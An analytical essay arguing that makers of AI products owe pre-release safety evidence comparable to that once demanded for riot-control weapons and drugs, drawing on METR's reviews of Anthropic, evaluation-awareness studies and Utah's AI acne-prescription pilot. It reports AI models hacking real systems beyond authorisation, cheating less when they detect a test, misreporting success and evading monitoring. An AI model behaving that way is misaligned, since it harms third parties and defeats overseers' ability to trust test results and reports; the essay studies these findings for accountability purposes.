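The panel's readers at least knew who had paid for the review, but police departments that adopted pepper spray in the early 1990s lacked such information about the research behind it. Many relied on the endorsement of the FBI, whose leading expert on the spray had done research supporting its use. In 1996 he pleaded guilty to taking $57,500 from a pepper spray manufacturer, and a court sentenced him to two months in prison.

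His findings may still be correct, but the conviction means that nobody should have relied on them without separate confirmation. The departments had no way of knowing this when they bought the spray. The damage would have been smaller if independently funded researchers had already repeated the work.

### Reviewing an AI company's case

AI companies run most of their safety tests themselves, and outsiders usually see the details only if the company lets them. Anthropic, one of the more open companies, argues in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that the risk of catastrophe from its models is low. Much of the report deals with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic breaks its case into numbered claims, such as that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also lists limitations, including that models may recognise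 tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic also had Claude, its own AI, review the assessment.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

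This is a much weaker endorsement than "METR agrees" suggests. The argument that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do great damage no longer applies once a more capable model replaces it. An argument based on good safeguards could also apply to the next model, but METR found that part unconvincing.

The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal report, which contained examples that led them to think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public version left those examples out, so even a careful reader would have been too optimistic. Anthropic may have had legitimate reasons to withhold each example, but together the omissions made its monitoring look better. METR could at least warn the public about this without revealing the examples. The heat beam's panel listed what was secret but did not tell readers whether the secret data made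 the weapon look safer or more dangerous.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as fairly lightweight and based solely on the internal report, so they checked Anthropic's account of its evidence rather than the evidence itself. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Still, a reviewer who knows that the company can block publication may soften a criticism without being asked.

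### More access, and doubts about independence

Five days before that review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a different arrangement, in which a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. The company said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the material and publish their conclusions. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to a Ukrainian news story, *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood" with Employee-Level Access* (Sizov, 2026). Anthropic gave up its veto but can still require redactions in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of its models' architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

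In November METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the risk that AI speeds up AI research. This time METR had a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Wider access may have helped METR reach that view, but the two reviews covered different subjects, so comparing them can't show how much it helped.

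Preparing for outside review can uncover problems before the reviewers start. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff gathering material to share with METR noticed a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, so the result depends partly on Claude's ability to recognise misconduct by Claude.

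Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has.

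Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic published the new terms. Giving up the veto answers part of the criticism, but not the point about authority. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate, yet METR's team now works on Anthropic's laptops and with its permission. A bank can't tell a government examiner to leave after an unfavourable report. If Anthropic did this to METR, it would face embarrassment but apparently no legal penalty.

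METR has also become a regular reviewer, like the heat beam's panel. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could compare what the public would see with what Anthropic knew. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of a report on Claude Opus 4.6 and published an account of how its review had changed between them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents that companies use internally, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR therefore knows the companies' methods well, but it could also grow used to their weaknesses. A second reviewer with different staff and funding would be a useful check on that.

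Better access may not be enough without agreement on what to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because they seldom make standardised claims that an auditor could verify or falsify. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, and a model may do well on an alignment benchmark because it learned in training to game it. The weapons programme is ahead here because an outsider with the data can check whether a weapon meets the 5% limit on significant injuries, though that limit may be too high. METR has nothing comparable to check in the claim that "the risk is low", so its reviews end in a judgement that readers can't reproduce.

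### What government testers get

Government institutes can sometimes test AI models before the public can use them. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. That autumn the institute and its British counterpart, now the AI Security Institute, jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Anthropic had the findings in time for its release decision, but the institutes did not publish them until about four weeks after the model came out.

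Testers may also receive a version of a model that the public never gets. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the British institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off. This is the right way to find out what a model can do if someone gets around the safeguards, but it doesn't measure how well the safeguards work. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which the model used to take a series of unauthorised actions. The institute itself reported the incident on 4 August 2026.

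## Should AI meet the same standard?

The argument for holding AI interventions to the standard that suits weapons has four steps:

1. A claim of low harm encourages people to use a product widely and to supervise it less.
2. Its maker therefore owes evidence, before release, on how severe the harms are, how often rare reactions occur and what happens when people misuse the product.
3. Makers of AI interventions make claims of the same form.
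4. They therefore owe the same kind of evidence.

AI makers should provide the same kind of evidence as weapons makers, but they need not run the same tests. This conclusion follows unless AI differs from weapons in a way that excuses its makers, and most objections are attempts to find such a difference.

### Which standard?

Weapons programmes often fell short of their own rules. The US Army, for example, issued the X26E Taser before the review board had evaluated it. If AI companies only had to match that practice, they could release a product based on tests of an older one. The standard for AI therefore has to be one that weapons makers were supposed to meet. The best-known candidate comes from a British inquiry into CS gas.

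In March 1969, a member of Parliament asked when the government would finish reviewing the effects of using CS gas in riot control. According to Hansard (1969), the record of parliamentary debates, a minister replied that there was no such review because the police had no intention of using CS on rioters. Five months later, police in Londonderry, Northern Ireland, fired 1,091 CS cartridges and 14 CS grenades in 36 hours. Feigenbaum's *The Science of Making CS Gas "Safe"* describes how the gas hung in the streets for hours and filled a room where a 16-month-old was sleeping.

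The Home Secretary asked Sir Harold Himsworth, a physician, to lead an inquiry. In a letter that December, Himsworth (1969) explained that if the civil authorities were going to have CS, his committee of three recommended viewing its effects from a standpoint "more akin to that from which we regard a drug" than a weapon. The Home Secretary accepted this, and a larger committee began a full study. It published its results in the Home Office's *Report of the enquiry into the medical and toxicological aspects of CS* (1971).

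As Feigenbaum quotes it, the report recommends considering the effects of CS "from a standpoint more akin to that from which a drug is regarded". This wording does not specify any tests, but later writers often turn it into a rule that such chemicals must undergo the tests a drug would.

The comparison led the committee to ask whether the gap between a safe dose and a dangerous one was wide enough, and whether the side effects outweighed the benefits. It also noted that a drug goes to one patient, while CS reaches everyone nearby, including children, pregnant women and the ill. This is a reason to be stricter with CS than with a drug, because a child who breathes CS risks its side effects without a patient's hope of benefiting.

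The committee cleared CS gas for use in civil disturbances. According to Hansard, the government had not banned the gas during the study. Dixon (1971), in *Use of CS gas*, objected that the human experiments had used fit young servicemen under controlled conditions, whereas an old person could not escape if several canisters landed in a doorway. He praised one recommendation, that the evidence on any such chemical should appear in scientific journals when the authorities release the chemical for civil use. But Feigenbaum reports that the committee arranged for journals to receive some experiments with more severe results only three to six months after its own report.

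It is also easy to claim that a product has met a vague standard. British police began trials of a hand-held CS spray in 1996, and two years later a Home Office minister said that scientists had tested it about as thoroughly as a new drug. Rappert's *Health and Safety in Policing* describes what they had done before the trials. Government scientists had given an opinion on the likely toxicity of CS mixed with its solvent. The Department of Health had looked up the solvent in standard reference books. A third document reviewed the literature on CS as a fine aerosol, although the police were getting a liquid spray. None of this involved a new experiment on the product, which released 25 times as much irritant per burst as American versions. In 1999 the government's own advisory committees noted that nobody had comprehensively studied the spray's effects in humans or systematically followed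 up the people sprayed.

Rappert suggests that treating a weapon like a drug should at least mean testing for known risks before approval and monitoring effects afterwards. That is a sensible minimum for AI too, provided the tests cover severity, rare reactions and foreseeable misuse.

### Do the premises hold for AI?

The history of CS fits the premise that a claim of low harm leads to wide use. In 1965 Britain's chief inspector of constabulary expected the police to use the gas "two or three times a year", according to the Macau Daily Times' *This day in history*. By 1998 CS spray had replaced the truncheon as officers' usual weapon of restraint, Statewatch wrote in *Medical reports condemn "chemical straightjacket"*. After the Police Complaints Authority found that officers had sprayed people from less than a metre away in 30% of the cases it examined, new guidance gave officers more freedom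 to use the spray and was no longer binding on police forces.

*A Historical Sociology of Teargas in Britain and the Empire, 1925-1965* (Mankoo, 2019) argues that the belief that tear gas was non-lethal helped make it a legitimate police weapon. That seems right, but it doesn't show how much of the later use resulted from the belief. The 1965 forecast was about driving armed men out of buildings, and officers would probably have used a can carried on their belts more often whatever anyone said about its safety. The City of London trial, in which officers carrying Tasers used more force, also shows the effect of having a weapon to hand rather than of a safety claim.

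For AI, the premise is most convincing when an institution decides how to use it. A health service is unlikely to offer patients a chatbot, or to stop paying staff to read its replies, unless it believes the risk is low. But most of the hundreds of millions of people who started using ChatGPT did not study any claim about its safety. In such cases, the number of people exposed has to justify the duty to provide evidence.

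That duty has to vary by product. The amount of evidence should depend on the worst harm a product could plausibly cause, how many people it will reach and whether they could recover. Testing a tool that suggests films on 300,000 people to rule out a harm to one in 100,000 would be excessive. The American Medical Association (AMA) has similarly asked for risk-based oversight of generative AI in medicine. Delay can also cause harm, which can justify accepting weaker evidence for people who have no other care.

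Products are hard to sort into trivial and serious ones because the same general-purpose assistant may suggest a film to one person and answer a suicidal message from another. It therefore makes more sense to ask for evidence about each serious use than to put the whole assistant in one category.

AI companies often make the same kind of claim as weapons makers. Examples include Anthropic's statement that the risk of catastrophe from its models is low and any therapy app's promise that it is safe. A company that tells users its assistant makes mistakes and can't replace a doctor is making a different claim, so on a strict reading the premise doesn't apply to it. But a disclaimer doesn't change who uses the product. OpenAI's figures imply that over a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent, so the company can foresee that people at risk of suicide will use its product,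 whether or not it recommends that use.

### Differences that might excuse AI

Researchers can measure a heat beam's dose in joules and find out roughly what dose begins to cause burns. Nobody knows how to measure the dose of a conversation, or how much would cause injury. Direct evidence is more necessary for AI without a measurable dose, but AI can still be held to a weapons standard. A researcher who knows how injuries increase with dose can learn something about weak exposures from strong ones. A chatbot's developer doesn't know that relationship, so they have to look for harm at the level of use people will reach.

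CS posed a milder version of this problem. Feigenbaum notes that its effects vary with the weather, the surroundings, illness and personal tolerance, which made it hard to say what dose was dangerous. For a chatbot, hours of use per day might serve as a rough substitute for dose, and an increase in harm with longer use would be a warning sign. But until someone has shown such a relationship, a developer has no basis for claiming a safety margin.

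Another objection is that a company can withdraw a hosted model in hours, whereas recalling weapons takes months. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days. Fast withdrawal is an advantage, but it doesn't undo the harm, and the company first has to notice the problem. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and one in a million does serious harm. If the company takes 60 days to notice and six hours to withdraw the model, about 6,000 people are harmed before it notices and another 25 during the withdrawal. Halving the withdrawal time would spare about 12 people, while halving the time to notice would spare 3,000. If the company has let people download the model's weights, it can't withdraw those copies.

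Frequent updates are a more serious difficulty. A company may replace its model several times during a trial that follows patients for a year. Yesil (2026), in *Regulating Medical AI Like Learner Drivers*, writes that regulators are finally admitting medical AI is "never truly finished". Weapons change too, as the Taser's new barb showed, but less often. Evidence about AI can therefore expire quickly, but that doesn't justify repeating a claim after its evidence has expired. A company that can't afford a new trial for every update can update less often, show that the change doesn't matter, or stop making the claim.

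People usually choose to use a chatbot, unlike people tear-gassed in a crowd. Consent may well justify letting people take larger risks, but it is a poor reason to give them less evidence, because they can't sensibly agree to a risk that nobody has measured. Patients usually consent to taking a drug, and regulators still require trials first. Some AI systems also affect people who never consented. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise, the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

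Finally, a chatbot may cause harm slowly, by changing what people believe or how they spend their evenings, and no trial of reasonable length will catch all such harm. Weapons can cause delayed harm too. Before the CS spray trials, some police officers had developed symptoms about six hours after exposure, and these lasted for days. Rappert found that the official review of the trials nevertheless didn't monitor delayed complications or how long effects lasted. Developers can't avoid all of this uncertainty, but they can be open about it by limiting their claims to the period they tested, such as eight weeks for an eight-week trial.

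### A model that recognises the test

The objections so far make evidence harder to collect or quicker to go out of date. An AI system may also behave differently because it is being tested, which a weapon does not do. Volunteers left the heat beam sooner in the field than in the laboratory, so people's behaviour can depend on the setting, but the beam itself was the same in both places.

In 96% of runs, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The UK AI Security Institute published this finding in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). The Chinese news site ifeng also gives the figure in *AI Has Learned "Mental Arithmetic" and Can Evade Monitoring?* (2026).

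The figure is alarming, but a model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, or believe it without acting on it. The figure also lacks a comparison with ordinary use. If the model also considers this possibility in 96% of real conversations, doing so may affect its behaviour in tests and in use about equally. If it does so in 2%, tests and real conversations are very different situations for the model.

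Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and sees no misconduct. If suspicion of being tested has no effect on the model's behaviour, the upper bound on the rate of misconduct is 3 in 1,000, or 0.3%, by the rule of three. Now suppose the model always behaves well when it considers that it may be in a test, and never considers this in ordinary use. Then only the 4% of runs in which it didn't consider this, about 40, are evidence of how it behaves in use. The upper bound becomes 3 in 40, or 7.5%, which is 25 times as high. The 96% figure alone doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

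cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses evidence that comes a step closer to behaviour. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to judge whether awareness of a test had influenced a substantive choice. It found such an influence in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But, as cheema complains, the company gives little or no estimate of whether the influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A developer that can say how often awareness mattered should try to say in which direction.

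Researchers have found that recognising a test can make a model behave either better or worse. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models recognise tests, notes that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences. Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other* cites a 2025 finding by OpenAI and Apollo Research that a model's reasoning about being evaluated reduced its covert misconduct. The essay contrasts this with later work at Google DeepMind, in which Gemini took more unethical actions when it read an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a hacking contest.

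The size of the effect also varies between models. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two of Anthropic's models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without an opening line that called it part of a benchmark measuring behaviour:

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
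| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

One sentence announcing the test cut Fable 5.2's cheating by about four-fifths but hardly affected Fable 5.1's. The experiment was small, took a couple of days, and covered a single task, using the wording change that peralice expected to be most revealing. An explicit announcement is also a stronger cue than a model's own suspicion that it is being tested. Still, the experiment illustrates how an update can change what a test result means. Someone who had checked Fable 5.1 and concluded that labelling a test did no harm would have been wrong about Fable 5.2.

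The same experimenter found that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across a wider set of traps, and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. But Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had a flaw. It may have cheated less on the traps partly because they were easy to recognise.

Other studies suggest that a model may recognise a test without behaving differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers could tell test prompts from ordinary ones by reading the internal activity of all six models they examined. The best readings rated a random test prompt as more test-like than a random ordinary one more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But a model can contain this information without using it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues' finding that reasoning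 models behave much the same whether or not they mention a test, and Nayan and colleagues' finding that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

These results don't necessarily contradict the Fable experiment, because they involve different models and different kinds of awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which tested 37 open models, argues that a safety claim based on benchmarks can mislead unless it specifies which kind was measured. The 96% is a rate of considering the possibility, so treating it as a rate of faking good behaviour would be this mistake.

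A model can also make the opposite error and take real people for part of a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the hacking exercise in which Mythos 5 had attacked real people through software they relied on. In the simulations, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

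This is why a developer can't dismiss bad behaviour in a test by saying that the model recognised the test. The model may also mistake a real network for a test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct in tests as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model may have recognised the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

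Studying real use avoids part of the problem, because the agents have no test to recognise. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with AI programming agents and found that the agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. But this evidence was available only after people had started relying on the agents, and it comes from programmers rather than patients.

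Apollo Research therefore asks for several kinds of evidence in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). A developer should be able to show that training didn't reward the model for subverting its developers, that strong tests found no tendency to do so, that the model never tried it in internal use, and that monitors would have noticed the reasoning behind an attempt. The last of these is getting harder to show. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the institute's December findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

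The duty to provide evidence remains, but this objection makes a clean result in a simulated test weaker evidence, especially for agents that could do damage and have some way to tell whether anyone is watching. The objection applies much less to a trial like Therabot's, which measured depression in real patients. For the chatbot, a conversation with a patient in the trial is very similar to one outside it, and the researchers care about how the patient feels weeks later.

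### Approval like a drug's

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, wants an approval system for AI modelled on that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026). Companies would have to prove to a regulator that a product was safe before releasing it. Hinton says a company must do about a billion dollars' worth of work to convince the FDA before it can sell a new drug, and he thinks AI should face at least that requirement (ITHome, *"Godfather of AI" Hinton Proposes FDA-Style Approval for AI*, 2026).

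He is right about who should carry the burden of proof for dangerous products, but the cost is a problem. Only the largest AI companies could afford a billion dollars. Requiring the same spending from everyone, including a university team with a therapy chatbot, would leave the market to the companies whose products reach the most people.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose requiring a licence to build or distribute powerful AI, partly because it would concentrate the technology in a few hands. They would rather make society better at withstanding misuse and accidents. Their argument is stronger against a regulator that approves general-purpose models than against asking the seller of a depression treatment to show what happens to depressed people who use it.

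Former FDA head Scott Gottlieb also argues against a single system. He says AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves should have its own rules, and that Congress should neither treat it as a commercial medical device nor leave it unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. A hospital that builds its own tool can monitor the patients more easily than a distant manufacturer can. But it can also overlook its own mistakes, so someone outside the hospital would still need to see the results.

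Approval may also produce less evidence than people imagine. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices had a registered prospective trial (one that follows patients forward from the start). Twelve had posted results, and three had been studied for outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

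Most of these devices never faced drug-style approval, so this isn't a failure of that process. Lunde partly blames a regulatory route that lets a maker rely on a device already on the market, much as the Army relied on the older Taser. Not every device needs a trial that counts deaths. A tool that only sharpens a scan may need just proof that the scan is accurate. But the finding is a good reason not to take comfort from the word "cleared" without asking what the regulator required.

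Regulators are now trying to let products out earlier, while evidence is still being gathered. A commission set up by Britain's medicines regulator has proposed provisional licences for new AI medical devices, modelled on learner drivers' L-plates. Makers would have to prove safety in real use before getting full approval, and mandatory monitoring would continue afterwards in case the AI's behaviour changed (Mills, 2026, *AI Medicine Regulation Gets L-Plate Approval Plan*). The FDA has a pilot scheme that lets makers of generative AI devices supply them to patients before proving they are safe, according to Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026).

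Provisional licensing could work well for products that people urgently need and whose early harms doctors would notice. But a product may stay in use without anyone ever producing the evidence. The Home Office approved CS spray a month before its trial ended. In 1999 its expert advisers suggested following up the people sprayed, but Rappert writes that no such information had appeared by early 2002. A provisional licence needs to expire automatically unless the regulator extends it.

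### Where the argument holds

The premise about wide use and relaxed supervision survives mainly for products that institutions adopt. Elsewhere the number of people exposed does the same work in the argument. The duty to provide evidence before release survives if it grows with the possible harm. The premise that AI makers claim the same thing as weapons makers is true of products sold for a particular purpose and of companies' own statements about risk, but not of every assistant. The conclusion then depends on the intervention:

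| Intervention | Does its maker owe the same kind of evidence? |
| --- | --- |
| AI that prescribes medicine | Yes. The harms are mostly physical and much like a drug's. |
| Mental-health chatbot | Yes, including evidence from patients, though some harms will appear only after release. |
| General-purpose assistant | Yes for serious uses that its maker can foresee, whatever the disclaimer says. |
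| Agent that acts on real computer systems | Yes, and clean results in simulated tests are not enough. |
| Tool that suggests films | No. |

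## What adequate testing of an AI intervention would involve

On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York company, began letting an AI prescribe acne treatments to people in Utah who had not seen a doctor. Utah normally requires a licence to practise medicine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes the state's rules for 12 months and states that this is not an endorsement. The company considers acne a good place to start because it is "well understood, low risk, and backed by decades of clinical evidence", according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

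That is a claim of low harm, and Utah has published enough about the pilot for outsiders to work out how far the pilot could support it.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Users of the app, Nolla Derm, pay $4.99 a month, answer questions about their medical history and scan their face from five angles. In 10 to 15 minutes the AI produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that it can prescribe only low-risk treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It can't prescribe pills, including isotretinoin (often sold as Accutane), an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects.

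The software also has "hard stops", rules that make it turn someone away or refer them to a doctor. They apply to anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, and to people with severe acne, organ impairment or a known reason not to use the drugs.

Doctors check less as the pilot goes on:

| Stage | Patients | What doctors check | Minimum length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The first 100 | Two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
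| 2 | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A doctor reviews at least 10% of cases each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a doctor | Until the pilot ends |

The AI can move to each later stage only if it has agreed with doctors at least 95% of the time, no patient has had a serious adverse event, and the state has approved the move in writing. The third stage could start as early as 28 December 2026.

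### What each stage can show

If none of 100 patients has a serious injury, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on the rate of such injuries. For 500 patients, the bound is about 0.6%. But in the first stage two doctors can stop a bad prescription, so an absence of injuries there is evidence about the AI and the doctors together. Only patients in the second stage use what the AI prescribed before a doctor has seen it. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, describes that stage as ending at the 500th prescription, which leaves about 400 patients and an upper bound of 0.75%. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports about 500 further patients, which would make the bound 0.6%.

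The first stage is better at finding errors, because each correction by a doctor reveals one before it hurts anyone. But a 95% target allows five disagreements in 100 prescriptions, and a result of five is compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 10%. How much that matters depends on the kind of disagreement, since choosing a different cream is usually harmless but mistaking a skin cancer for a pimple could be fatal. The state also requires that the AI miss no hard stops, which is a more useful test than the percentage. But a hard stop for pregnancy won't protect a woman who doesn't yet know she is pregnant. And if the doctors review the same photographs and answers as the AI, they may miss the same things.

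The pilot is too small to detect rare drug reactions. Clindamycin can, rarely, cause severe inflammation of the bowel, even when applied to the skin. A reaction that affected one patient in 10,000 would have only a 5% chance of appearing among 500 patients, and one that affected one in 1,000 would have a 39% chance. Many such reactions would also have happened if a doctor had written the prescription. The AI would be at fault if it failed to ask about earlier bowel disease or ignored diarrhoea that a patient mentioned at a weekly check-in.

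The testing is also likely to miss harms that develop slowly. Someone who joins in the last week of the second stage may have used the cream for only a few days when the AI moves to lighter supervision, and a skin cancer that the AI missed might not become obvious for months. Patients should count towards the 500 only after doctors have followed them for long enough to detect such harms.

Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If none contained a serious error, the upper bound on the rate of serious errors would be about 0.03%, much lower than the pilot can establish. But KSL's report doesn't give the number of errors, and that number wouldn't measure how many people would be injured.

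In the third stage, some errors will go unnoticed for a while. Suppose the AI writes 5,000 prescriptions a month and makes a serious error in one per 1,000, and that these errors cause no symptoms that would trigger a review. Doctors who review a 10% sample then have a 59% chance of seeing none of the month's five errors. After three months, there would still be about a one in five chance that they had seen none of the 15.

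The pilot seems a reasonable way to introduce mild creams. It could rule out a serious injury rate of several per cent, which is valuable for a product that has never been used on the public, but it can't show that serious injuries are as rare as one in 10,000 patients.

### Writing down the claim and the comparator

A maker could put its evidence into a test file, a set of documents that a buyer or regulator can check before release. The file would begin with a claim precise enough to be proved wrong. For Nolla, the claim might be that among adults with mild to moderate acne, fewer than one user in 1,000 will suffer an injury within six months that results from a wrong prescription and needs medical care.

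Writing this part takes a few days of argument among doctors, statisticians and lawyers. It also restricts what the marketing department can promise, which may be the bigger drawback. A maker should never drop this part, because nobody can choose the right tests without it.

The file should then state what the AI is being compared with. Utah's pilot compares it with doctors judging the same cases, which is useful for finding mistakes. But Nolla says it wants to close an "access gap", so many of its users might otherwise have bought something at a pharmacy or done nothing. To learn whether the AI reduces harm overall, researchers could randomly offer some people the app and others a telehealth appointment, and ask a third group to carry on as usual. Each extra group needs as many people as the first, and researchers would have to follow up with everyone.

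Comparisons with doctors also depend on how the tester counts agreement. In January 2026 Utah started a similar pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. The AI recommended a renewal in 72% of cases, and at least one of two doctors agreed in 97% of those, according to figures quoted by Human Progress. Requiring only one of two doctors to agree is a lenient rule. If each doctor independently agreed with the AI only 83% of the time, at least one would still agree in 97% of cases. Real doctors probably tend to agree with the AI on the same cases, so each doctor's rate was probably higher than 83%, and the state should publish those individual rates.

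A maker does not need a control group when the harm would almost never happen without the intervention. For example, if an AI sent isotretinoin, which can cause severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman with no warning, that single case would be enough to show a problem.

### Testing the people and behaviour the pilot tries to avoid

Utah keeps many susceptible people out of the pilot, which is sensible at this stage, but the claim of low harm must exclude them as well. Fadul hopes eventually to treat patients from the age of 13. Teenagers would need their own expensive study, with closer supervision and specialists in treating them. A maker can skip tests on a susceptible group only if its product reliably keeps that group out, which a general-purpose chatbot can't do for suicidal users.

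A maker should test whether its exclusions work. Nolla could hire 20 adults to act as difficult patients for a week. They might deny being pregnant, scan someone else's face, wear make-up or use an older sister's identity documents, and none of them would have to use a cream. The state says outside auditors will stress-test the software's guardrails, which could include tests like these. Such tests are so cheap that a maker should skip them only if no plausible mistake or lie could lead to serious harm.

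### How many people, and how serious a harm

The size of the trial should depend on how many people will use the product and how many serious injuries would be acceptable. If the harm has no other cause and no one in the trial suffers it, the rule of three gives:

people to test ≈ 3 × expected users ÷ acceptable number of injuries

Suppose 100,000 people will use an acne AI. If the limit is 1,000 cases of a rash that clears up within a week, a trial needs 300 patients. If the limit is 100 cases of an injury that needs hospital treatment, it needs 3,000. If the limit is one case of a permanent injury, it needs 300,000, which is more people than will ever use the product. No trial can support that last claim, so the maker has to prevent the injury another way, such as by keeping the drug off the AI's list.

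Utah follows roughly this reasoning. Its policy office says it is less willing to test a use at all when a wrong answer could do more harm or the harm would be harder to undo. For example, it excludes emergencies and unstable patients.

Doctors' time for a pilot like Nolla's need not be expensive. If a doctor takes five minutes to review a case and their time costs $200 an hour, reviewing 100 cases twice and another 500 once would take about 58 hours and cost under $12,000. Extending the second stage to 3,000 patients would cost about $50,000 and could support a claim of fewer than one serious injury in 1,000. Extending it to 30,000 would cost $500,000, and recruitment would probably be a bigger obstacle than money. These figures exclude the cost of following patients afterwards, but they are far below the billion dollars that Hinton mentions.

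A test also needs enough patients for each type of treatment. Utah originally let Doctronic's AI move to lighter supervision after 250 renewals in total. Split equally among ten groups of drugs, that would have been 25 renewals per group, and a group with no errors would still have had an upper bound of about 11% on its error rate. The state now requires 250 renewals within each group, which lowers the bound to about 1.2%. It also removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the list.

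A maker can skip the large trial when the worst plausible harm is mild and reversible, or when the trial would need more people than will use the product. In the second case, close supervision of every user has to replace the trial.

### Who checks the file

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in an April letter that it had learned of the Doctronic pilot only after the state and the company signed their agreement. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board has since formed a working group that meets regularly with the policy office, and the office's director told KSL that board members were involved in developing Nolla's pilot.

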